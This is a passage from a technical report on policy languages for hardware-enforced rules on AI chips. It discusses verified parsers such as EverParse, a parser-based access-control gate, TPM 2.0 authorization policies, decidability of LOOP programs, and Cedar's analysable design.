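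Finally, the signature should cover exactly the bytes that the parser reads. In the invented file the signature always starts at byte 73, so the chip can find it without interpreting anything. The chip checks that the file has 137 bytes, copies it, verifies the signature, and only then runs the parser on the 73 signed bytes. An operator without the signing key cannot get any input to the parser. The parser still has to be strict, because someone may steal the key or a signer may approve a faulty file.

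A valid signature does not show that a policy is current, so an operator who prefers an old policy could reinstall it. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) describes a defence against this. Each policy has a signed record containing its hash and a version number, and verifiers never go back to a lower version. Extending a policy's validity requires only the ordinary policy key, but changing its meaning raises the version number and also requires a more privileged root key.

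### Parser generators

Programmers can follow most of these rules by hand, but generating the parser from the grammar leaves less room for mistakes. Hammer, a toolkit built by LangSec researchers, lets a programmer write the grammar inside an ordinary program. Bratus and colleagues illustrate it with the start of a DNP3 message, which has a four-bit sequence number, four one-bit flags and a one-byte function code. Responses also have 16 status bits, which are illegal in requests. The programmer writes a small parser for each piece, such as one that accepts only function codes 1 to 33 in requests, then joins the parsers in sequence or as alternatives. The resulting parser automatically rejects any flag combination the programmer has not listed.

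Generated parsers can have bugs too. ASN.1, the notation behind X.509 certificates, was supposed to let tools check messages against a formal description. Bratus and colleagues found 95 published vulnerabilities that mentioned ASN.1. Of these, 45 mentioned BER, its permissive encoding, and 26 mentioned DER, which allows only one encoding per value. The counts come from a simple keyword search, but they suggest that a strict format does not guarantee a correct parser.

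EverParse, a parser generator from Microsoft Research, addresses this problem by producing C code together with a mathematical proof that the code is correct. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, describe the version for binary messages. The programmer writes a description that looks like a C data type with conditions attached. This one defines a message of two numbers in which the second must be at least as large as the first:

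```
typedef struct _Limits {
  UINT32 warning;
  UINT32 maximum { warning <= maximum };
} Limits;
```

EverParse translates the description into F*, a programming language designed for proofs. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then fills in most of the proof steps. If the programmer had written only the condition `maximum - warning >= 10`, EverParse would refuse to generate a parser, because the subtraction could produce a negative number, which this type cannot represent. Adding `warning <= maximum &&` in front fixes this.

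For every possible input, the proof establishes four things about the generated code:

- It stays within the memory it is allowed to read and write, which rules out leaks like Heartbleed.
- Its arithmetic never overflows, unlike the symbol counter in the FORCEDENTRY attack.
- It accepts a message exactly when the message fits the description.
- It never reads the same byte twice, so nobody can change a value after the check.

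The proof depends on software that could have bugs, including F*, Z3 and the tool that translates F* into C. It also cannot show that the programmer described the right format. Programmers can attach small pieces of code to a description, for example to copy values out of a message. EverParse proves that this code uses memory safely, but not that it does what the programmer intended.

Microsoft uses EverParse in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. The host computer has to check network messages from virtual machines because a malicious one could attack it with malformed messages. Swamy and colleagues replaced the hand-written parsers in Hyper-V's network switch with more than 23,000 lines of C, generated from about 5,000 lines of format descriptions. EverParse took 82 seconds to generate and verify the code on a laptop. The new parsers met the acceptance limit of a 2% slowdown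 per byte. According to slides for the IETF, the Internet standards organisation, EverParse code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

A separate Microsoft team reviewed and fuzzed the parsers and found no bugs. Several existing fuzzers stopped being useful because the new parsers rejected all their inputs, so none reached the code behind them. Microsoft has not published the details of these tests, but the deployment shows that verified parsers can run in widely used commercial software without a serious loss of speed.

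### A policy engine that is only a parser

In most systems, a parser checks the form of a request and separate code decides whether to allow it. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a parser that does both. A program called a gate copies the policy, the request and information about the user into a single 75-byte block. EverParse generates the parser, whose grammar accepts the block only if the policy allows the request.

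They built the gate for a web server that controls equipment. The 75 bytes have this layout:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user's role: 0 for none, 1 for operator, 2 for administrator |
| 1 | Number of requests from this user's session in the current minute |
| 2–3 | The user's permissions, one bit for each |
| 4–67 | Eight rules of 8 bytes |
| 68–71 | A number standing for the requested web address |
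| 72 | The requested operation, such as GET (read) or POST (submit) |
| 73–74 | Two empty bytes, to which the description attaches the final conditions |

Each rule has 4 bytes for a web address, 1 for the operations it allows, 1 for the minimum role and 2 for the permissions required. In their example, two rules control access to the page /api/policy:

| Rule | Operations allowed | Minimum role | Permission required |
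|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET and POST | Administrator | Configure |
| 2 | GET | Operator | Read sensors |

An administrator with all three of the system's permissions sends a POST request. Rule 1 matches on address, operation, role and permission, so the parser accepts the block. An operator who may read and write sensor data then sends the same request. Rule 1 fails because the operator's role is too low, and rule 2 fails because it allows only GET, so the parser rejects the block. If the operator sends a GET request instead, rule 2 matches and the parser accepts the block. The same program handles all three cases, and only the 75 bytes differ.

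The gate compares permissions as bits. The number 1 stands for reading sensors, 2 for writing to them and 4 for configuring the system. The operator can read and write, so its permissions are 1 + 2 = 3, or 011 in binary. Rule 1 requires 4, or 100. A bitwise AND of 011 and 100 gives 000, which differs from 100, so the operator lacks the permission.

The full decision function is:

```
allow if  count < 50
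      and at least one of the 8 rules satisfies:
          requested address = rule's address
          and requested operation is among the rule's operations
          and user's role >= rule's minimum role
          and user's permissions include the rule's permissions
```

The system adds 1 to the count before each decision, even for requests it then rejects. A user's fiftieth request within a minute therefore fails even if the rules would otherwise allow it.

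### What the theorem covers

Iammongkol and colleagues prove that for every policy, request and user session, the generated parser accepts the 75 bytes if and only if the decision function allows the request. EverParse and Z3 first prove that the C code accepts a block exactly when its bytes satisfy the conditions in the description. A short proof on paper then shows that substituting the contents of each byte into those conditions gives the decision function.

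The first part covers every policy because the rules are part of the input. There are 2^600 possible blocks of 75 bytes, far too many to test individually, but Z3 checks all of them at once. An administrator can therefore change the rules without repeating the proof. Adding a new web address requires rerunning the tools and installing new firmware. Adding a new kind of condition to the rules also requires new proofs.

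This arrangement resembles Petrie and Aarne's idea of making numbers in a parameter file easier to change than firmware. But the gate accepts a new policy from any user with the administrator role, and on an AI chip that user might be the operator whom the rules are supposed to restrict. A guarantee processor would instead have to verify the authority's signature before accepting an update. The gate's method of installing updates is still useful. It checks the new policy with a second generated parser, then replaces all the rules at once while other requests wait, so no decision mixes old and new rules.

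### Denying by default

Unused rules contain the hexadecimal address number DEADDEAD. No real page has this number, so an unused rule never matches, whatever its other fields contain. If all eight rules are unused, the gate rejects every request, so programmers do not have to remember to add a final "otherwise, deny".

Momot and colleagues advise against giving certain values in a field a special meaning, as the gate does when it marks unused rules with DEADDEAD. They would add a separate field that shows whether a rule is in use. If a request could contain the special value, it might match an unused rule. The gate relies on a separate program, the extractor, to prevent this. The extractor reads the web request, looks up the address in a fixed list and rejects any address that isn't there. Iammongkol and colleagues wrote it in 1,264 lines of F* and proved that it never produces the special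 value.

The extractor also prevents some common attacks on security gateways. A 2019 flaw in the firewall software OPNsense let attackers open a forbidden page by adding "?api/core/menu" to its address. The firewall's policy was correct, but one function checked only whether a permitted address appeared anywhere in the requested one. The gate compares whole addresses byte by byte, so the altered address would match nothing. A user also can't claim a higher role in a web request, because the gate takes roles only from the login system. In 2024, attackers could bypass the login on some Palo Alto Networks firewalls because the software trusted a field in the request.

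### Proof cost and coverage of a real firewall

The description of the gate has 245 lines, from which EverParse generates 3,966 lines of C. A decision with eight rules takes at most 17 billionths of a second on a laptop processor. The cost of the proof rises much faster than the number of rules:

| Rules in one proof | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 seconds | 1.0 GiB |
| 8 | 19 seconds | 1.3 GiB |
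| 16 | 76 seconds | 7.0 GiB |
| 24 | 252 seconds | 21.2 GiB |
| 32 | Failed after about 525 seconds | More than the 24 GiB available |

Iammongkol and colleagues avoid this limit by splitting a long list of rules into groups of eight. A request is allowed if any rule matches, so a program can check each group separately and allow the request if it finds a match in any of them. Each group takes about 16 seconds to verify, however many groups there are.

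They tested this method on the access list of OPNsense 19.1.7, which has 201 address patterns. Some patterns contain wildcards, such as one that covers every page whose address starts with api/firewall/. Expanding the wildcards gave 420 addresses, which fit into 64 groups with room for 92 more rules. The proofs took about 17 minutes, and each decision took at most about a millionth of a second.

This result shows that the format can represent a real firewall's access list, but the working system has only eight rules and no groups. Splitting the list into groups also requires code to combine their results, and the proofs do not cover that code. The working system passed all seven end-to-end tests, but they ran on an emulated computer, so there is no evidence yet from ordinary use.

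### What the format cannot express

The gate has no wildcards, because a parser from EverParse reads its input in one direction and cannot go back to try another match. Someone has to list every address, and a page whose address has two spellings needs two entries. Each user has one role, and the roles form a single ranking, so a policy cannot describe two departments with separate powers. It also cannot require different people to request and approve a change.

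Rules can only add permission. If a policy allows a whole department to use a page, its author cannot exclude one member by adding a rule, and has to rewrite the permissions so that no remaining rule matches that person.

On an AI chip, the gate's address field could stand for a type of workload and its role field for a class of licence. Iammongkol and colleagues suggest a similar change for industrial control protocols. Limits on computation would need larger fields, however, since the request counter has only one byte and the limit of 50 is a constant in the description. Counting 10^26 operations one by one would need 87 bits, but the largest whole numbers in the 2022 version of EverParse's language have 64. The chip could instead count in units of a trillion operations, which would bring the limit down to 10^14 units.

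### What the gate still trusts

Iammongkol and colleagues list nine assumptions, six of which apply on any computer. Those six include that the proof tools and the C compiler are correct and that each permission bit is independent of the others. The weakest of the six is that a short piece of hand-written code copies values into the 75 bytes correctly. If it put the user's role in the wrong place, a correct parser would still check the wrong data. The code has no branches or loops and always copies the same fields to the same places, so a reviewer can compare it with the layout line by line. Iammongkol and colleagues tested this code but did not prove it correct.

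The other three assumptions concern the system that runs the gate. That system uses seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have proved that its code follows its specification. seL4 isolates the system's parts from each other, so a bug in the login software cannot overwrite the gate's memory. But the version used here includes some unverified startup code and drivers, and seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. A guarantee processor could not rely on that assumption, since its owner might tamper with the hardware.

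The login software is unverified too. If it wrongly gives an operator the administrator role, the gate will correctly apply the rules for administrators. Similarly, if a faulty counter on an AI chip reported too few operations, the gate would correctly apply its rules to the wrong count. The theorem also does not show that a policy is sensible. Unlike the gate, the engine of the policy language Cedar is hand-written code, which its developers check against a formal model with tests instead of a proof.

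### Authorization policies in TPM 2.0

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a more widely used security processor, already enforces policies made from a fixed set of commands. It is a small chip or firmware component that protects secret keys in most modern computers, and Windows 11 requires version 2.0. A TPM can require certain conditions to hold before it uses or releases a secret. For example, it may release the key to an encrypted disk only if the computer started with approved software.

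TPM 2.0 calls this feature enhanced authorization. It works in four steps:

1. The computer opens a policy session, and the TPM sets a running hash to zero.
2. The computer sends a policy command. Commands can require a password or a signature, compare a stored number with a limit, or refer to the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs), which contain hashes of the software that has started.
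3. The TPM replaces the running hash with a new hash, computed from the old one, the command and the command's data. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 for each further condition.
4. The computer asks for the secret, and the TPM compares the running hash with the one stored alongside the secret. If they differ, it refuses.

Sending two commands in a row requires both conditions to hold. For alternatives, the PolicyOR command takes a list of up to eight hashes and checks that the running hash is one of them. It then replaces the running hash with a hash of the whole list, so every alternative leads to the same result. An author can combine these commands into a tree of conditions. The command set has no loops or variables, and each command does a limited amount of work.

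The TPM does not need a parser for policy files, because it stores only the final hash, typically 32 bytes long. The computer has to supply the steps, and if it omits or changes one, the hashes won't match. But reviewers can't tell from the hash alone what the policy allows, so they need a separate copy of the steps. *Making TPM Extended Authorization Practical* (Ghozal and Gunn, 2025) presents a tool for building and debugging these policies. The tool records how it computed each hash so that an author can reload the policy and change it later.

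### How a signer can change a TPM policy

A fixed hash causes trouble when conditions change. Installing a new version of Linux changes the PCR values, so a disk key tied to the old values would become unavailable. The command PolicyAuthorize solves this by letting the holder of a signing key approve new policies later. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) gives the calculation. The TPM first checks that the signer has signed the current running hash. If so, it discards that hash and computes a new one:

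```
h1 = H(0 || PolicyAuthorize || name of the signer's key)
h2 = H(h1 || label)
```

Here H is the hash function, || joins pieces of data, and the label lets a signer separate policies for different purposes. The result depends only on the signer's key and the label. A disk key tied to h2 is therefore available under any policy the signer has approved with that label, including ones written years after the disk was encrypted.

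Linux systems use this method for disk encryption. A tool from systemd, the software that starts and manages most Linux systems, calculates which PCR values a new version of the operating system should produce and signs them. According to openSUSE's *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (2026), the computer stores the expected values and the signature in a small file that it reads at startup. After an update, it only has to replace this file. The signing key can be on the encrypted disk, which suits an owner protecting their own data. On an AI chip, the authority would have to keep the key away from the operator.

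PolicyAuthorize does not cancel earlier approvals. If the signer approved a version of Linux that turned out to have a security flaw, the old signature still works unless the policy also checks a version number. A related command, PolicyAuthorizeNV, compares the running hash with one in the TPM's permanent memory, so overwriting the stored hash cancels the old policy. This requires access to each TPM, whereas with PolicyAuthorize a signer can publish one signature for many computers.

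Some users wanted both kinds of policy at once, so that a disk would open only if the maker of the operating system and the computer's owner had both approved the software. Lennart Poettering, who created systemd, wrote in *PCR signing / enrolling on UKI and validation by systemd-cryptenroll* (2024) that as far as he could see this was "not expressible in the TPM policy language", because both commands replace the running hash instead of adding to it. Another participant, Andrei Borzenkov, disagreed, pointing out that systemd already combined other commands that replace the hash.

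The systemd developers eventually solved the problem outside the policy language. In a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, they described splitting the key into parts and protecting the parts with two different policies. The computer needs every part to open the disk, so both policies must allow the disk to be opened.

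## Termination, bounded cost and analysability

TPM policies and the eight-rule gate have no loops, so both reach a decision after a small, fixed amount of work. Engineers often call formats like these "not Turing-complete" and treat the phrase as a safety guarantee. matklad's *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (2024), a blog post, argues that the phrase stands in for several useful properties that have little to do with Turing-completeness. Three of them matter for rules on a chip, and a language can have one without the others:

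- **Termination:** the policy engine eventually reaches a decision on every request.
- **Bounded cost:** it reaches the decision within limits on time and memory that engineers know in advance and the hardware can afford.
- **Analysability:** an algorithm can always answer questions about all possible requests, such as whether two policies are equivalent.

A guarantee processor that inspects traffic needs bounded cost. A government deciding whether to approve a rival's policy needs analysability.

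### Total languages and LOOP programs

In a total language, every program stops with a result on every input. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposes one with two main rules. Every built-in operation must return a value, so 0/0 equals 0. A function may call itself only on a part of its input, such as a list without its first item, so the input shrinks with each call and the recursion must end.

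Totality makes proofs easier. In Turner's language, the usual rules of algebra hold, whereas in an ordinary language a reviewer can't assume that e − e = 0 for every expression e, because computing e might never finish.

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described an even simpler total language in 1967. Its programs, called LOOP programs, store whole numbers of any size in named registers. They can set a register to zero, add 1 to it, copy it to another register, or repeat a block of instructions. This program doubles X:

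```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

The machine sets the number of repetitions to the value of X when it enters the loop. If X is 5, the machine adds 1 to X five times, so X ends at 10. If it checked X again after each repetition, X would keep growing and the loop would never end.

Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, a class that includes multiplication, powers and the xth prime number. Ackermann's function is the standard example of a function that is computable on every input but grows too fast for any LOOP program to compute. Turner's language can express it because its functions can take other functions as inputs.

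These limits hardly affect practical programs. matklad explains that an ordinary program can be rewritten in primitive recursive form if its running time stays below 2^(2^N) for an input of size N, and almost every useful program is faster than that.

### Programs that stop too late

Putting the doubling program inside another loop gives a program that always stops but may take far too long:

```
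X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

X starts at 1 and doubles N times, so it ends at 2^N. On a processor that does a billion additions a second, the program takes about a second for N = 30, 585 years for N = 64 and 40 trillion years for N = 100.

A third level of nesting can produce a tower of exponents (2^2^2...) whose height is the input. An input of 4 gives 65,536, and an input of 5 gives a number with 19,729 digits. Meyer and Ritchie wrote that a program whose running time needed seven levels "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because for any input above two it would outlast the Milky Way.

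Meyer and Ritchie also proved that a limit on running time can be calculated from a program's length and depth of nesting, but the limit is far too loose to be useful. For N = 10, the program above executes 1,025 instructions, not counting the loop markers, while the calculated limit is a tower of seven 2s with a 10 on top. No algorithm can always do better, because they proved it undecidable whether a program with three or more levels of nesting runs substantially faster than its nesting suggests.

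A language can have this problem without numbers. A blog post at dotat.at describes a function that joins a list to a copy of itself. Ten calls turn one item into 1,024, and another 263 calls would produce a list with an item for every atom in the universe. The "billion laughs" XML file grows in the same way. If each of 40 lines in a configuration file defines a list as two copies of the previous one, a single item becomes about 1.1 trillion.

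Dhall, a total language for configuration files, has the same weakness. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (Haskell for all, 2020), by Dhall's author, acknowledges that short Dhall functions can run for longer than the age of the universe and gives Ackermann's function as an example.

Some languages do allow software to calculate a useful upper limit on a program's time and memory before running it. *Simplicity* (O'Connor, 2017) presents a blockchain language without loops or recursion that is designed for this purpose. File size alone would be misleading because the file stores repeated parts only once. O'Connor's program for one step of the SHA-256 hash function has 3,274,442 parts when written out in full, but only 1,130 of them are distinct. A guarantee processor could use a similar calculation to reject, before installation, a policy that would need too much time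 or memory.

### Instruction budgets

An instruction budget can force programs in a Turing-complete language to stop. The policy engine starts a counter at, say, one million, subtracts 1 for each instruction and ends the program when the counter reaches zero. The two-line loop that starts at 7 and keeps subtracting 2 forever would then end after a million instructions. Ethereum's fee for each operation, called gas, works this way.

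Turner describes the same trick inside a total language. If a programmer knows an upper limit on the number of steps a function needs, the function can take that limit as an extra input and count down from it.

Giving every program a timeout ensures that they all stop, but it does not solve the halting problem. The problem is to predict whether a program will stop as written, and a timeout changes the program. Computer Things describes a keynote speaker who mistakenly said that a programming language had solved the halting problem because all its programs had a timeout.

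A budget also limits only the resources it counts. O'Connor (2017), in *Post's Theorem and Blockchain Languages*, notes that if one instruction can copy any amount of data, memory use can grow exponentially with the number of instructions. To avoid this, Ethereum charges different amounts of gas for different instructions, but Perez and Livshits, in *Broken Metre*, found very little correlation between the gas a program used and the processor time and memory it took. Designers of a guarantee processor would have to measure the time and memory each instruction uses on their own hardware.

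They would also have to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If the engine allowed the request, an operator could evade the rules by sending requests that take a long time to evaluate, but denying it might stop a licensed training run. Denial is safer, but reviewers would want to know whether any legitimate request could exhaust the budget. O'Connor says there is no practical, general way to answer this for Ethereum programs.

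### Why LOOP policies are not analysable

Suppose each request has a number n, and a policy allows the request only if it can find whole numbers a, b and c from 1 to n, and an exponent k from 3 to n, such that a^k + b^k = c^k. A LOOP program can check this by trying every combination, so it always stops. The policy is equivalent to one that denies everything, but only because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem.

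No algorithm can answer such questions for every pair of LOOP programs. The proof turns any program P into a LOOP policy:

1. On request n, the policy runs P for n steps. matklad shows that a bounded loop can do this by repeating a calculation that carries out one step of a Turing machine.
2. If P has finished by then, the policy allows the request. Otherwise it denies it.
3. The policy is therefore equivalent to "deny everything" exactly when P never stops.

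An algorithm that could always compare two LOOP programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

*The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) showed that an algorithm can decide whether two LOOP programs are equivalent if neither has a loop inside another loop, but that the problem is undecidable once programs can have two levels of loops. Ordinary rules soon need two levels. Meyer and Ritchie's program for subtracting one register from another has two, and checking an operation count against a limit takes a similar calculation. A language designer can avoid this by making numeric comparison a single instruction and leaving out loops.

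Some questions about LOOP programs are still decidable. A reviewer can find out whether a policy allows request 7 by running it on that request, because the run always ends. Rice's theorem makes the same question undecidable for Turing-complete languages, where the run might never end, so the theorem doesn't carry over unchanged to LOOP programs. Hoyrup's *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) characterises exactly which properties of these functions are decidable.

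Researchers have also made cost questions decidable by simplifying the programs. *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs* (2019) describes earlier work that let a loop end early and an "if" statement take either branch regardless of its condition. An algorithm can then determine whether a program's values grow no faster than a polynomial. *Tight Polynomial Bounds for Loop Programs in Polynomial Space* (2020) reports a method that finds exact polynomial limits for every program in such a language.

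The simplified program can do everything the original can, so any limit that holds for the simplified program also holds for the original. But the method would not help anyone review what a policy allows, because it turns "if the chip has a licence, allow, otherwise deny" into "either allow or deny".

### What a budget makes decidable

If policies have an instruction budget, an algorithm can in theory check whether two of them always give the same answer, even in a Turing-complete language. A policy that stops after a million instructions can read only a limited amount of its input, so the algorithm only has to run both policies on a finite number of requests and compare the answers.

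There are too many possible requests to test them all. A request with a 64-bit operation count, a 64-bit chip number and a 64-bit date has 2^192 possible values. A billion computers that each tested a billion requests a second would need about 2 × 10^32 years. O'Connor says that gas "technically" avoids Rice's theorem but leaves an exponential search.

Simplicity has the same gap between theory and practice. Its programs have fixed-size inputs, so a complete table of a program's inputs and outputs could answer any question about that program. For the SHA-256 step, the table would take up 2^776 bits.

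Software can sometimes avoid the search, as the solver Z3 did for the eight-rule gate, which makes only simple comparisons. But a policy author can write a short, fast program that defeats this approach. For example, a policy could allow everything if the SHA-256 hash of one request field equals a particular value. To learn whether any request satisfies this condition, a reviewer would have to find an input with that hash, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible. The policy's author might already know such an input, so the condition could be a backdoor.

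### Is Turing-completeness a red herring?

*Stateful Turing-Complete Policies* (2015), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, proposed that websites let users write their own access rules as Turing-complete code. A website would pass the requested operation and a signature to the user's program and proceed if the program returned 1. Users could adopt a new signature method, or require approval from several people, without waiting for the website to change. Petrie and Aarne want general-purpose logic on AI chips for similar reasons. In a later tweet quoted by The Tech Panda, Buterin called Turing-completeness a "red herring" and argued that a program's ability to store information between runs matters more.

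matklad gives a fuller version of the argument. A program that would finish after a billion years is as useless as one that never finishes, so engineers who worry about endless programs also need to worry about slow ones. Banning Turing-completeness doesn't stop slow programs. Metering does, and so does making the work clearly proportional to the size of the input. Engineers can meter programs in any language, so the ban adds little. The post at dotat.at adds that the ban can make code harder to read, because programmers have to replace simple recursion with lists and padded loops.

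The usual reply is that analysis matters more than halting. Haskell for all (2017) says that people don't care much whether Dhall programs halt, since a program that halts may still take too long, and that the advantage is being able to analyse programs without running them. The Continuations blog post *On-Chain versus Off-Chain Computation, Turing Completeness and Zero Knowledge Proofs* makes the same point about blockchains. A gas limit caps how long a new contract runs, but can't be used to predict how the contract will affect the rest of the system.

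The reply is right that analysability is more valuable than termination, but it overstates how much Turing-incompleteness helps with analysis. According to Continuations, people could predict the effects of new contracts if the contract language were not Turing-complete. The LOOP language is not Turing-complete and its programs always terminate, yet no algorithm can decide for every pair of LOOP programs whether they are equivalent, so analysability needs tighter restrictions than termination does.

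Total languages make it easier to prove facts about particular programs. Haskell for all gives the example of a Dhall test that confirms, for all numbers at once, that no number is greater than itself, although such tests work only in limited cases.

Useful analysis is also possible in some languages that allow unrestricted recursion. Digital Asset designed DAML, its language for business contracts, without recursion, partly so that a tool could check contracts for authorisation errors. According to the dotat.at post, written by someone who worked there, adding recursion didn't hinder the tool, because it ignored most of the data and looked only at which statements a program could reach. A tool like this can rule out certain errors, but it can't determine exactly which requests a policy allows.

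O'Connor suggests a way to keep much of the flexibility that Buterin wants without running arbitrary programs on the chip. The requester does the hard computation and submits evidence, which the verifier checks with a simple procedure that always stops. For example, an operator could submit the chain of signed licences linking a chip to an authority, so the guarantee processor wouldn't have to search for it. In principle, this works for any condition that a program can confirm, because the evidence can be a record of every step the program takes. The check is fast relative to the length of the record, but the record may be enormous.

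The table compares several kinds of policy language, including Datalog, which derives new facts from existing ones by applying rules.

| Policy language | Does every policy stop? | Is there a useful cost limit in advance? | Can an algorithm always tell whether two policies are equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Datalog without arithmetic | Yes | Yes, for a fixed set of rules and a limited number of facts | No |
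| LOOP programs without nested loops | Yes | Only for short programs with small inputs | Yes |
| LOOP programs with nested loops | Yes | Not in general | No |
| Turing-complete language with an instruction budget | Yes | Yes, if the budget accounts for time and memory correctly | Only in principle |
| Turing-complete language without a budget | No | No | No |

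## Cedar and policy languages built for automatic analysis

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS). An application sends each request to Cedar's policy engine, which allows or denies it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers left out loops and several other common features so that software could answer questions about every request a policy might receive. They built Cedar for cloud applications, but many chip rules also specify who may do what and under which conditions.

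AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports about 1.17 million downloads and names MongoDB and StrongDM among the companies that use Cedar in production. Cedar's official guide covers version 4.5 of the language, and its core library was at release 4.11.0 by May 2026. Amazon Verified Permissions, a cloud service that runs Cedar policies for other companies, is moving from Cedar 2 to Cedar 4, but it does not automatically upgrade incompatible policies, according to AWS's *Amazon Verified Permissions upgrade to Cedar 4 FAQ*. A chip in service for years would face the same problem, so each policy file should state which version of the language it uses.

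### Requests and rules

A request to Cedar has four parts:

- **Principal:** who is asking, such as a chip operator.
- **Action:** what they want to do, such as start a workload.
- **Resource:** what they want to do it to, such as a cluster of chips.
- **Context:** temporary facts, such as the current time.

The first three are entities, which are records with a type and a name. An entity can have attributes, such as a cluster's number of chips, and can belong to groups, which can belong to larger groups.

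A policy is a set of rules that each begin with "permit" or "forbid". (Cedar's documentation calls each rule a policy.) This rule lets an operator start a workload if the licence is valid and the cluster has at most 512 chips:

```
permit (
  principal is Operator,
  action == Action::"startWorkload",
  resource is Cluster
)
when {
  context.signatureValid &&
  context.now < context.licenceExpires &&
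  resource.chips <= 512
};
```

The scope, in round brackets, limits which requests the rule applies to. The conditions follow in curly brackets. Cedar has no operators for checking signatures or reading a clock, so the guarantee processor has to do both and pass the results to the policy engine as facts.

Suppose an operator makes two requests on 1 March, with a correctly signed licence that expires on 1 June:

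| Test | Request 1: 400 chips | Request 2: 600 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scope match? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Is 1 March before 1 June? | Yes | Yes |
| Are there at most 512 chips? | Yes | No |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

No rule forbids the second request, but Cedar denies by default. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. An authority could therefore add this rule to stop work on a suspicious cluster without changing the permit rule:

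```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"startWorkload", resource)
when { resource.underInvestigation };
```

If the first cluster came under investigation, the engine would deny the first request too. The eight-rule gate cannot express such an exception. The order of Cedar's rules does not affect the decision.

### The schema and the validator

A schema lists the types of entity, their attributes and the kinds of request that are possible. The two rules above need this one:

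```
entity Operator;
entity Cluster { chips: Long, underInvestigation: Bool };
action startWorkload appliesTo {
  principal: [Operator],
  resource: [Cluster],
  context: {
    signatureValid: Bool,
    now: datetime,
    licenceExpires: datetime
  }
};
```

"Long" means a 64-bit whole number. Cedar's validator checks each rule against the schema before use. It would reject a rule that misspelt "chips" or compared the number of chips with text. It also requires a rule to check that an optional attribute is present before using it.

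Validation is optional in Cedar, and the engine ignores the schema when it decides a request. A guarantee processor should therefore accept only validated policies, and the software that supplies facts has to use the types the schema declares.

The validator does not catch every error. Cedar's operator reference warns that the engine generally ignores a rule that causes an error, so a forbid rule may fail to block a request. Suppose an authority wants to cap a project at 10^26 operations, counted in units of a trillion:

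```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"startWorkload", resource)
when {
  context.opsUsed + context.opsPlanned > 100000000000000
};
```

An operator who has already used some operations could declare 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 planned units, the largest number Cedar can represent. Adding the used units to the planned units then overflows, so the engine skips the forbid rule and the permit rule lets the workload start. The policy author can prevent this by moving the cap into the permit rule, where an error leads to denial. The author can also compare the planned units with 100000000000000 minus the units used, which cannot overflow if both counts are zero or more.

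### Which operators Cedar has

| Kind of data | Available | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | And, or, not, if-then-else | |
| Whole numbers | Comparison, addition, subtraction, multiplication | Division |
| Text | Equality, matching with a wildcard (`*`) | General regular expressions |
| Sets | Whether a set contains one, any or all of some given values | Testing a condition on each member, adding up members |
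| Groups | Whether an entity belongs to a group, directly or through other groups | Recursive relations that the author defines |
| Special types | Dates, IP addresses, decimal numbers | |

Cedar also has no general loops, no way to store a value for later and no access to files or networks. Its formal grammar is published, so a chip designer could generate a recognizer from it.

### Turning a policy into a formula

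To check a policy against all possible requests, AWS's tools translate it into a logical formula. They pass the formula to CVC5, a solver like Z3, which searches for values that make the formula true.

Suppose the author of the chip rule typed `||` ("or") instead of `&&` ("and") before the last condition, and a reviewer wants to know if the policy ever allows a workload without a valid licence. The analysis has four steps:

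1. Replace each fact with an unknown: s for whether the signature is valid, t for the time, e for the expiry date and c for the number of chips.
2. Translate the faulty rule: (s and t < e) or c ≤ 512.
3. Add the situation that the reviewer wants to rule out: not (s and t < e).
4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy both formulas.

The solver could return an invalid signature and c = 1, which the tool turns into a concrete request that the reviewer can try. With the correct rule, the combined formula would be (s and t < e and c ≤ 512) and not (s and t < e). This is a contradiction, so the solver reports that no solution exists, which rules out a counterexample among all possible requests.

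The real translation also covers default denial, forbid rules and errors. It represents numbers with 64 bits, as the engine does, and gives a special value to any expression that fails. A reviewer who asked whether a project could exceed its cap would therefore find the overflow in the forbid rule above.

The translation has two properties that make the answers reliable:

- **Soundness:** if the solver finds no violation, no request violates the property.
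- **Completeness:** if the solver finds a violation, a real request causes it, so there are no false alarms.

The questions also stay decidable. Cutler and colleagues proved soundness and completeness on paper. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) then proved both in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Her proofs cover five analyses, including those that check whether a policy denies everything and whether two policies are equivalent. They assume the solver is correct.

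They also assume that the engine has a record of every entity that the policy or request mentions. Torlak notes that without this assumption, missing records could break nearly every interesting property. A chip's operator might benefit from withholding a record. For example, if the cluster's record were missing, the rule about investigations would cause an error and the engine would skip it. The guarantee processor therefore has to refuse requests with incomplete records.

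### How groups nearly made Cedar undecidable

Groups were the hardest part of the translation. In valid data, a group cannot contain itself, even indirectly. Without this rule, a solver could produce an impossible request in which two clusters each belonged to the other, and the reviewer would get a false alarm.

The obvious solution, adding the rule "for every group g, g does not belong to itself", may cause the solver to run out of time or return "unknown". This is because "for every" ranges over an unlimited number of possible groups, and formulas with such quantifiers are undecidable in general.

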